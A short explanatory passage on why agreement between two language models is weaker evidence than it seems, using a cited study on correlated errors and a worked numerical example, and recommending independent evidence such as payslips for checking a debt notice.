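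The objection to relying on agreement between models is that they make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of benchmark results, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors were independent and they chose at random from three wrong answers, about 0.4% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. If they were both wrong on the same 5% of questions and gave the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, 3.4% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong.

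In this example, the error rate is still about two thirds lower when the models agree, so a second model can be worth consulting. But an official who thinks the models' errors are independent would trust an agreed answer far too much. For a debt notice, an employer's payslips would be a better second source than another model, because they can contain evidence that neither model had.
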